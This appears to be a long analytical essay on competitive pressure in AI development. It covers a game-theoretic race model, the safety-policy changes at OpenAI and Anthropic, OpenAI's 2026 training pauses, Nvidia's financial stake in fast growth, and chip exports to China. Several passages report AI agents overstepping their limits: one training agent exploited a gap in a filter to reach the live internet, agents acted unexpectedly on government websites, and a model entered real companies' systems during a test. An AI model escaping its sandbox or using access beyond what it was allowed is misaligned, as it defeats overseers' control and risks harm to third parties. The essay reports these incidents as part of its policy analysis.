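Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all choose the same s. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety effort by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x/m. Beating a rival is worth s × e, because either team's AI would be safe with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. But the team is also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it x/n. It is no longer worth cutting when

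(s × e) / m = 1 / n, so s = m / (n × e).

If this comes to more than 1, s is 1, meaning teams put in full safety effort and there is no risk. With m and e both at 1, two teams put in half of the possible safety effort, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams, so that e is 0.5, removes the risk.

That last result is less hopeful than it looks, because it depends on the teams' ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They lead to these risks of disaster:

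| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, m = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, m = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, m = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, m = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, m = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety effort equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to take a bigger risk and overtake it. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead makes only 30% of the maximum safety effort.

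In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish their test scores and can try each other's products, so the right-hand column is probably closer to the truth. In that column, two teams that halve their enmity still face a 42% risk.

The model can't refute Huang, because Armstrong and colleagues assume the trade-off he denies, that every bit of safety effort lowers a team's score. Huang's view would correspond to a very large m, where ability matters so much that a team gains almost nothing by skimping on safety. Doubling m lowers the risk in every column, as the last row shows. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead is a reason to doubt that m is large enough to make the trade-off negligible, at least among companies whose models are only weeks or months apart.

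The percentages aren't forecasts, and some of the assumptions make the race look worse than it is. In the model, the teams race only once, so they can't learn from a smaller accident as OpenAI did from the Hugging Face break-in, and no government sets a minimum safety standard. An enmity of 1 seems far too high for two American companies, though perhaps not for the United States and China. On the other hand, each team in the model knows exactly how much risk it is taking, while real developers may underestimate theirs.

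### Rules that depend on rivals

AI companies have changed their safety rules as we would expect from the model. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might "adjust" its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly, and noted that OpenAI already faced accusations of lowering its standards. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would also consider releasing a model with what it called "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one.

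A company can reasonably defend releasing a dangerous model when one is already available, because the second adds less danger than the first did. But if every company adopts this rule, the least careful one decides what all of them may release.

OpenAI also stopped testing before release whether a model could manipulate people or produce effective propaganda, and relied instead on terms of service that restrict political uses. Dropping the tests might have saved time in a race, but OpenAI might equally have decided that they weren't useful. The change is therefore weaker evidence about competition than the rule on critical risk, which explicitly mentions rivals.

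Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 attracted more attention because the company had made a stronger promise. Under its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard on its own.

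Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. For example, the think tank RAND had concluded that nobody could yet keep out the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require government help.

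Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement to Business Insider, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports.

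Rivals didn't make Anthropic's tests ambiguous, and they aren't the reason that perfect security is out of reach. But a company without rivals could have waited for better tests and better security. Competition explains why waiting looked like such a disadvantage. A Wall Street Journal article attributed the change to competitive pressure, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly calls an oversimplification that "doesn't seem wrong".

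Anthropic was also acting on a prediction, since it admits that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that drops the promise fears that a reckless competitor will win or fears losing sales.

The new policy retains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race similarly becomes more careful as its lead grows. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the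 end of May.

### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that a leading company can pause training on its own. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

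OpenAI paused without waiting for its closest rival, Anthropic, to do the same. Anthropic had just argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's decision is evidence that competition does not make it impossible for one company to pause alone.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that this couldn't happen, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In the same week, it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly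 on US government websites. Work resumed on October 1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

Neither pause seems to have done OpenAI serious harm. Astra was on sale by September 11, less than four weeks after the first announcement, and was so popular that the company ran short of compute. But the pauses were brief, and OpenAI was repairing specific faults that had already embarrassed it. We can't tell from them whether the company could stop for six months because of a danger that nobody had seen yet.

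They also count against the claim that there is no trade-off between speed and safety. OpenAI had been monitoring the training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. After the break-in, it had to stop work and extend the monitoring. Competition may have caused the gap, since full monitoring is expensive and rivals were close, but engineers may also have misjudged which runs were dangerous.

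OpenAI thinks that competition limits how long it can pause development. In September, Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, Siddiqui reports. In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praised competition for driving progress and giving people choice, but also called for limits on how far AI should surpass people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, and described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has an interest in emphasizing that disadvantage because it wants its rivals to follow the same rules, although it would be odd to ask for shared rules if caution had no disadvantage.

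OpenAI and Anthropic seem to worry about each other more than about any other competitor. If so, much of the pressure to cut corners on safety comes from inside the US. An American law could reduce that pressure by holding both companies to the same standard, whether or not China agreed to slow down.

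## Why chip suppliers gain from speed, and Nvidia's case against slowing

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, but both run their models on Nvidia's chips. "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia could expect to make money whichever developer won, as long as they all kept buying. In September 2026, Huang became the industry's most prominent opponent of pacing.

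### What Nvidia earns and what it owes

In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and made a profit of $65.3 billion, or more than $700 million a day. Data center sales made up $107.6 billion, or 93%, of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It costs Nvidia only about $25 to produce $100 worth of goods, so when it loses a sale, most of the revenue it loses would have been profit.

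Nvidia promises to buy memory and factory capacity years in advance. These commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, according to Nvidia's August quarterly report (2026), and to $390 billion by October, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes. Production cost Nvidia about $29 billion in the October quarter. At that rate, it would need more than three years to use up what it has promised to buy.

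Nvidia's promises to buy parts make a fall in orders more expensive. Suppose a customer cancels a $100 order. If Nvidia hasn't yet committed to buying the parts, it loses the $75 it would have made. If it has to pay for the parts anyway and can't use them for another customer, it is $100 worse off. A delayed order does less damage, but parts for one generation of chips may not fit the next, and Nvidia has just started shipping a new generation, Vera Rubin.

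This has already happened on a small scale. In early 2025, after Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip designed for China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and parts it had agreed to buy. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell to about 61% that quarter and returned to 72% in the next. If a tenth of Nvidia's present commitments went unused, it would lose $39 billion, about 60% of its latest quarterly profit. Some of the agreements let it cancel or reschedule before it places firm orders, but it warns investors that it "may be unable to reduce these commitments" if demand disappoints.

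Nvidia also depends on a few very large buyers. Three customers accounted for 44% of its revenue in the six months to July, and five owed 70% of the money customers had yet to pay it. Some of these customers are manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so Nvidia's filing doesn't identify every company that ends up with the chips. But Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, generated a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing power from its customers.

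Nvidia has invested heavily in the developers too. In July it held $99 billion of shares in other companies and had promised to invest another $25 billion, some of it in companies that make AI models. Gains on its shareholdings provided about a sixth of its pre-tax income in the first half of its financial year. Fortune reported in 2025 that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. It also reported that some investors worried about "circular" deals, in which a supplier's money returns as sales and makes demand look stronger than it is.

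In the largest of these arrangements, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to cover part of OpenAI's rent and power payments at a data center campus in Ohio if OpenAI defaults, up to $105 billion. In return, the campus will use Nvidia's hardware almost exclusively. The leases run for 20 years and the first building isn't due to open before 2028, so Nvidia could be liable well into the 2040s, unless OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating to end the guarantee. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

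All this gives Nvidia a strong interest in continued growth, but not in speed regardless of risk. An accident that ruined OpenAI, or led Congress to ban large training runs, would hurt Nvidia far more than a few months of pacing. A farsighted chip company might therefore support some caution. But the accident might never happen, and pacing would hurt the company's next few quarterly results.

### What a delay would cost Nvidia

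Suppose that 30% of Nvidia's data center sales serve frontier training, and that all of those orders arrive one quarter late. The revenue that moves is

0.3 × $107.6 billion = $32 billion.

Without that money, Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter would have been about $83.5 billion, 46% more than a year earlier and roughly the same as in the quarter to April. If the delayed orders arrived in the following quarter on top of the usual ones, Nvidia would lose little more than three months' interest, or about $400 million at 5% a year. If the customers canceled instead, it would lose about $24 billion of gross profit, nearly a third of its operating income for the quarter.

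Pacing would more likely delay the whole schedule. If training orders double every year, each quarter's orders are about 19% higher than the last, so a one-quarter delay would leave orders 16% lower than they would have been in every later quarter. On $32 billion, that is a loss of about $5 billion a quarter, and it grows with the market.

Nvidia may not lose even that much, because other customers may want the chips. In August it told investors that it was short of supplies, so a buyer who postponed an order would probably have freed up chips for somebody else. Let t be the share of data center sales that serves frontier training, d the share of those orders that buyers postpone, and r the share of the freed chips that Nvidia can resell at once. The shortfall in a quarter like the last one is

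$107.6 billion × t × d × (1 − r).

| Share of sales serving frontier training | Buyers postpone every order, and nobody else wants the chips | Buyers postpone half, and others take half of the freed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11 billion | $3 billion |
| 30% | $32 billion | $8 billion |
| 50% | $54 billion | $13 billion |

Shareholders could lose much more than the company. In the quarter to July, Nvidia bought back shares at an average price of about $209, which values the company at about $5 trillion. Investors pay that much because they expect years of growth. If the prospect of pacing lowered the share price by 5%, shareholders would lose about $250 billion, nearly eight times the revenue that moves in the main example. Huang co-founded Nvidia and was one of its largest shareholders, so he had both a personal and a professional reason to reassure investors.

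### How much demand depends on the frontier

The 30% is an assumption, because Nvidia doesn't publish how much computing goes to training new models, research experiments, or answering users' questions. It divides its data center revenue by type of customer, with $60.1 billion in the October quarter from the biggest cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion from everyone else.

Nvidia gave the nearest thing to an official estimate on a call with investors in November 2025. It expected about half of its long-term opportunity to come from work that big cloud and internet companies already do, such as choosing what to show people on Facebook. It described spending by model builders such as OpenAI and Anthropic as another source of growth. If model builders made up all of the other half and used 60% of their chips for training, frontier training would account for 30% of sales. But Nvidia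 was forecasting where demand would come from, and current sales may be quite different.

Huang's account of demand suggests that pacing would do Nvidia little harm. In February 2026 he told investors that "compute is revenues", according to Fortune (2026). He meant that an AI company needs chips to produce tokens, and needs to produce tokens to earn money. On this view, companies buy chips mainly to serve paying customers, who would still be there if the next model came three months late. Wider use of existing models would need more chips, and so would some safety work, such as OpenAI's monitoring.

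Both of OpenAI's pauses happened during the October quarter, and Nvidia's revenue still rose 20% from the quarter before. This is weak evidence about how a slowdown would affect sales, because the pauses lasted only a couple of weeks each and customers had probably ordered their chips long before. Nvidia's promise of another $111 billion to its suppliers is stronger evidence, because it came during a quarter in which the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Either Nvidia's managers didn't expect one to happen, or they thought they could sell the chips anyway.

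Nvidia described demand differently when it reported its results in August, attributing accelerating demand partly to "multiple frontier labs scaling in parallel". It said that a year earlier a single lab had been driving the construction of data centers. By this account, competition between developers, which the pacing proposals are meant to restrain, has helped increase demand for Nvidia's products.

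Developers also pay for much of their computing with money from investors who are betting on far better models. If those investors expected to wait longer for such models, they might put in less, and developers would then have to cut back on chips for everyday use as well as for training. This is probably how pacing could hurt Nvidia most, and no estimate of the training share would include it.

Nvidia may also worry about the measures that would accompany pacing. It warns investors that regulation, permit delays and local opposition could hold up data centers, and that restrictions on its support for other companies' models could damage its business. It believes that open models increase demand for its products, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, where developers share them. A rule that delayed only the largest training runs would not affect most of this business. But a government enforcing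 such a rule might start by tracking chips, which are easier to count than experiments.

### Other suppliers

Most of Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments will go to memory makers and to manufacturers such as TSMC. Nvidia would still owe them much of this money if its customers postponed their orders, so a short delay would hurt the suppliers less than it would hurt Nvidia. TSMC also makes chips for phones and for Nvidia's competitors. High memory prices have put off PC buyers, so memory makers could sell more to PC makers if they accepted lower prices.

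The equipment maker ASML has more to fear from a long slowdown. Suppose a factory owner has 100 machines, replaces 10 of them a year and wants to increase output by 20% a year. The owner buys 30 machines. If growth slows to 10%, the owner buys only 20. Output still rises, but machine sales fall by a third. A delay of three months might hardly matter to ASML, because factories take years to build, but its customers would cancel expansions if they expected slower growth to last.

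AMD designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and it gains from fast growth for the same reasons. It might mind a slowdown less, because it would have more time to improve its products before developers placed their next big orders.

Someone's business doesn't determine their view of pacing. Google designs AI chips and builds models, but Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI work, was among those who expressed sympathy with Amodei's appeal, 정 reports. Unlike Nvidia, Google uses many of its chips itself and earns most of its money from advertising.

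### What Huang said about slowing down

Huang's most cautious remark was that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina's headline dates this to August 2026, but the article places it alongside the All-In Summit, a technology conference held on September 14, two days after Amodei's appeal. Trump phoned Huang while he was on stage there and called fear of AI a hoax. Huang didn't repeat the word, but said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science. Dina points out that this is a claim about the evidence and leaves open how likely a disaster is.

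The next day, at Dreamforce, Huang argued that companies could manage the risks of AI if they had good enough environments to test it in, and that the country needed no new laws. Taken literally, that would rule out even a law to help companies slow down voluntarily. Competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law, so developers might need an exemption to slow down together. Under Huang's approach, each company would decide alone whether to slow down, and Amodei and Altman think caution is hardest in that situation.

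He used stronger language in the CBS interview later that week. Asked about predictions that AI could end the world by 2030, he put the chance at 0% and said the US should go as fast as it can. He added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe or unfinished and that nobody was asking it to, according to Free Press Journal. This is probably true of Nvidia's chips, but the safety debate is about the models that other companies train on them.

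Huang's 0% covers only the end of the world, and only until 2030, so someone could accept it and still favor a delay to prevent a catastrophe in 2035, or a cyberattack next year that kills thousands of people. Dina notes that AI developers themselves don't claim the risk is zero, and instead publish risk estimates and danger thresholds. Huang may have used "0%" loosely, to mean that he wasn't worried. As a literal probability it would be hard to defend, because no evidence could raise it.

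On September 29, Huang had lunch at the White House with Trump, Amodei and other executives. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings. Amodei reportedly replied that it was important to be honest. The executives had just agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had drafted and Huang had helped promote to the AI labs.

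Huang was also leading a campaign to call AI "super intelligence", and Trump made that the government's preferred term the same day. When Huang said "AI" by mistake on a White House panel, he corrected himself and promised to "get good at this". The name was an odd choice because superintelligence, in its usual sense, is what worries the people he was trying to reassure.

Huang resigned on November 12 after reports about his private life, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia made Colette Kress, its finance chief, interim chief executive. The company's customers, commitments and interest in fast growth have not changed.

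Throughout the autumn, Huang opposed new laws and wanted each company to judge the safety of its own products. Signing a statement of principles is consistent with that position. His remarks about pausing and about going as fast as possible are also consistent with each other if he meant that companies in control of their technology should hurry and the others should stop.

But Huang became more certain and dropped the condition. Dina describes the CBS formula as the opposite of his earlier advice. The change is more striking because some companies had just given reasons to think the condition applied to them. In the week of the interview, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, though it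 said the model stopped each time it detected that the systems were real. By Huang's earlier standard, OpenAI at least had a good reason to pace itself.

### How to weigh an interested witness

Nvidia's interest in fast development doesn't make Huang wrong. When he gives an argument, anyone can check its premises, and its merit doesn't depend on who makes it. He argues that safety is an engineering problem, for example, and parts of that argument hold up. But he gave no calculation for his 0% estimate, and nobody can test it in time to act on the result. People have to trust his judgment to believe it, so what he stood to gain matters.

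The way to discount such testimony is to ask how likely the witness would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI development needs to slow down. The figures below are invented:

| What you hear | Chance of hearing it if slowing is needed | Chance of hearing it if slowing isn't needed | Your new belief that slowing is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
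| A chip executive says there is no need to slow | 85% | 95% | 47% |
| An independent expert says there is no need to slow | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| A chip executive says to slow down | 15% | 5% | 75% |
| An AI developer says to slow down | 70% | 40% | 64% |

The new belief is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two. The chip executive's reassurance hardly changes your belief, because you expected to hear it whether or not it was true. A warning from the same executive would change it much more.

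Huang may be sincere. Someone who doubted that the world needed far more computing would probably not have built Nvidia or promised its suppliers $390 billion. Sincere optimists tend to end up running companies like Nvidia, so their optimism is weak evidence that things will go well. Huang saw his customers' plans years ahead, so his opinion on how many chips they would buy deserves more attention than his opinion on whether they could control their models.

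AI developers who favor pacing have interests both for and against it. A slowdown that binds everyone could protect the leaders from competitors and reduce their enormous computing bills, and critics suspect that the regulation they want would do the same. Their warnings of danger also advertise their models as powerful. But developers make money by releasing better models, and they know more than outsiders about what those models do in testing. Their warning therefore gets some weight in the table, though less than a warning from Nvidia would.

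Some of what they say is no easier to check than Huang's 0%. Amodei's guess about how much unused value existing models have helps him argue that pacing would sacrifice little, and it also gives customers a reason to use his products more. Anthropic's timing also invites suspicion. It saw no need to pause when OpenAI did in August, but a month later Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A company would behave this way if it wanted to avoid bearing the cost alone, or if it sincerely believed that a pause by one company achieves little.

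Actions that cost money are better evidence than statements. OpenAI stopped training its best models and used some of its computing power to monitor them, which it would have been less likely to do if it thought the danger was imaginary. These actions are imperfect evidence, because the company had been embarrassed and wanted to show regulators that it was responding. The break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence, because the victim was another company and OpenAI had nothing to gain by inventing it.

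Huang's most informative comment about slowing down was probably that companies should pause or pace themselves if they felt out of control, because it had no obvious benefit for Nvidia. OpenAI's admissions make that situation hard to dismiss as hypothetical.

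## The race argument for and against selling chips to China

Nvidia wants American AI to develop as fast as possible, but it also wants to sell chips to China, which the race argument treats as America's rival. On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang, back as chief executive 11 days after resigning, defended both positions before the Senate Banking Committee. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that America "must win the global AI competition". The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed that losing was "not an option", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). But Scott also said that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut".

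### Two ways to win

Dario Amodei has long wanted to keep chips from China. In an essay in January 2025 about the Chinese company DeepSeek, he argued that well-enforced export controls could decide whether China matched the US in powerful AI. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Export controls reduce the number of good chips that Chinese developers can get.
2. With fewer chips, they train weaker models, run fewer copies of them and try fewer ideas.
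3. The US stays ahead for longer.
4. It can use the extra time to make itself secure, or to make AI safer.

The first step is the easiest to test, because analysts can roughly count chips. The second is weaker than it seems, because Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones while using a small fraction of the compute.

Huang and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, want the world to depend on the American AI stack, meaning US chips, software, models and cloud services sold as a package. Their reasoning also has four steps:

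1. If Washington allows it, Chinese companies will buy American chips.
2. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will then sell fewer, so it will have less money to improve them and fewer programmers who know how to use them.
3. Chinese developers, and countries that might have bought from Huawei, will go on depending on American technology.
4. The US will keep its lead, and could threaten to cut off the supply.

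Software matters a lot in this argument. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, which the company has developed for almost 20 years, and switching to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Huang fears that a ban would force China to do that work. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he told investors in 2025, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The argument's first two steps, that China buys the chips when it can and that Huawei suffers, are the ones to test.

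### The H20 and the H200

The Biden administration began requiring licenses for the most powerful AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just below the limits, and a year later the administration lowered the limits. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It is rated at about 148 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training, compared with 989 trillion for the H200, a chip of the same generation. But the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's, so it is much better at running finished models (inference) than at training new ones.

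In early April 2025, the chip industry expected the Trump administration to restrict the H20. Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, and the White House dropped the plan, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). The Commerce Department restricted the chip later that month. It reversed the decision in July, and Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses, S&P Global reports. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's select committee on China, objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

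The US granted the licenses in August, after a summer of lobbying and a meeting between Huang and Trump. Saari, a policy fellow at the AI Now Institute, recounts that China's internet regulator then banned companies from buying the H20. The US had itself banned the chip within the previous six months or so.

Selling China the H200 is a much bigger concession than selling it the H20, because the H200 computes more than six times as fast. Trump announced in December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports, the arrangement sent the chips from Taiwan to the US, where the government collected a 25% tariff, and then on to China.

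In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began to review applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Sellers had to meet security conditions and show that American buyers had an adequate supply. The US government approved ten Chinese customers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

### Beijing says no

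This time the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In July, officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips for inference where possible. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large imports to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

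The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to October 25. At around $25,000 a chip, that would be roughly 100,000 chips, while 600,000 would be worth $15 billion. Nvidia may have sold some of the stockpile earlier or not yet counted it as sold, but the figure could also be wrong.

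On November 17 Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she didn't say why. Nvidia may have had little reason to send more, since so many chips were apparently stuck in Hong Kong. It was also under heavy political pressure. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes its new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

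Huang still argues for selling to China within limits the government sets. But Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January, which Kress gave before Huang returned, assumes no revenue from data center computing in China.

Nvidia still has customers in China. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export legally. At list prices the order is worth more than $35 billion, almost 15 times as much as the quarter's H200 sales. People who argue only about the H200 can therefore overlook most of what Chinese companies are trying to buy.

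### How much the chips would add

The table shows how long a given number of H200s would take to repeat two known training runs, which is one way to judge the chip's importance. The times are based on Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train Grok 4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, which took far less, and on the assumption that the chips reach 40% of their theoretical speed.

| H200s | Time to repeat Grok 4's training | Time to repeat Kimi K2 Thinking's |
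|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (received by each of several Chinese companies) | 4 years | 12 days |
| 100,000 (roughly what $2.4 billion buys) | 5 months | 29 hours |
| 200,000 (the reported limit on Beijing's approvals) | 10 weeks | 15 hours |
| 600,000 (the reported Hong Kong stockpile) | 24 days | 5 hours |

A company with 10,000 H200s can't train on the scale that American companies could in 2025, but it can easily build the kind of efficient model that has kept China close behind. With several hundred thousand, Chinese companies could also train on that scale, though no single company would get the whole stockpile, and American training runs have probably grown since Grok 4.

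So the number of chips sold to China matters far more than whether any are sold at all. For much of 2026, the US government was willing to allow sales, and the Chinese government did more to keep the number down.

Chinese companies want more Nvidia chips than they can get. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US government doesn't allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. Memory shortages have raised prices everywhere, but companies probably wouldn't pay this much if they could get equally good Chinese chips.

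### Would a ban help Huawei?

Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, the 910C does about 80% as much arithmetic as an H200 and reads its memory about two thirds as fast. If Huawei met its target, its 2026 output of 910Cs would equal fewer than 500,000 H200s.

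The difference is larger than raw speed suggests. Chen Jing, of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the state newspaper Global Times that training needs thousands or tens of thousands of chips to work together reliably for months. Chinese chips can already handle much of the easier work of inference. In June, Huawei and a branch of China Mobile tested Huawei's chips on a live network with long inputs, a task that suits the H200's fast memory.

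In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chen estimates that the H20s and H200s already in China could support companies' current operations for another 6 to 12 months. Expanding their clusters to train the next generation of leading models is harder. The admission is notable because Global Times usually emphasizes how little American controls achieve.

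Huang's case depends on what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei lacks customers, an American ban will help it, because buyers that Nvidia turns away can order from Huawei instead. But if its factories lack machines, the ban will at first only let it charge more for the same number of chips. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and the price of smuggled servers suggests that demand far exceeds supply. So in the short run, a ban probably hurts Chinese developers more than it helps Huawei.

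The long-run effect could be different, because higher profits would help pay for new factories and research, and more programmers would learn to use Huawei's chips. Chen, who has no reason to help Nvidia, thinks customers will depend much less on CUDA once they can run their models reliably on other chips. Chen's view is the best evidence for Huang's position.

The United States could also sell China chips while denying it the machines to make them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. If those controls worked, Huawei couldn't easily expand production, and Chinese companies would have a strong reason to keep buying from Nvidia. This is probably the most coherent version of the American stack argument, although equipment makers would lose sales in place of Nvidia.

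The Chinese government has been the biggest problem for Huang's argument. Chinese companies want American chips, as he predicted, but their government won't let them buy all they want, which protects Huawei's market whatever the US does. The policy it reportedly adopted in July was especially awkward for Huang because it let Nvidia supply chips for training, where Chinese companies most need help, but reserved as much inference as possible for Chinese chips.

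American officials gave Beijing an obvious reason to refuse the chips. In July 2025 Lutnick said on television that the US wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. That December, Sacks himself said China was rejecting American chips because it wanted to be independent of them.

Huang can answer that China wants independence because American policy is unreliable. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, told Global Times that the US eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licenses. This argument has some merit, but China was already trying to make more of its own chips in 2015, seven years before the first controls on AI chips. And China's dependence on American chips gives the US leverage only if the US is willing to cut off the supply. The more credible that threat is, the more China will spend on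 replacing the chips.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power in a foreign data center. Scott said there were reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS filed a rule to restrict the practice on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent company. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the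 threshold. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days to get a license.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is odd for an agency to announce this about its own rule, and it suggests that the Commerce Department did not lead the change.

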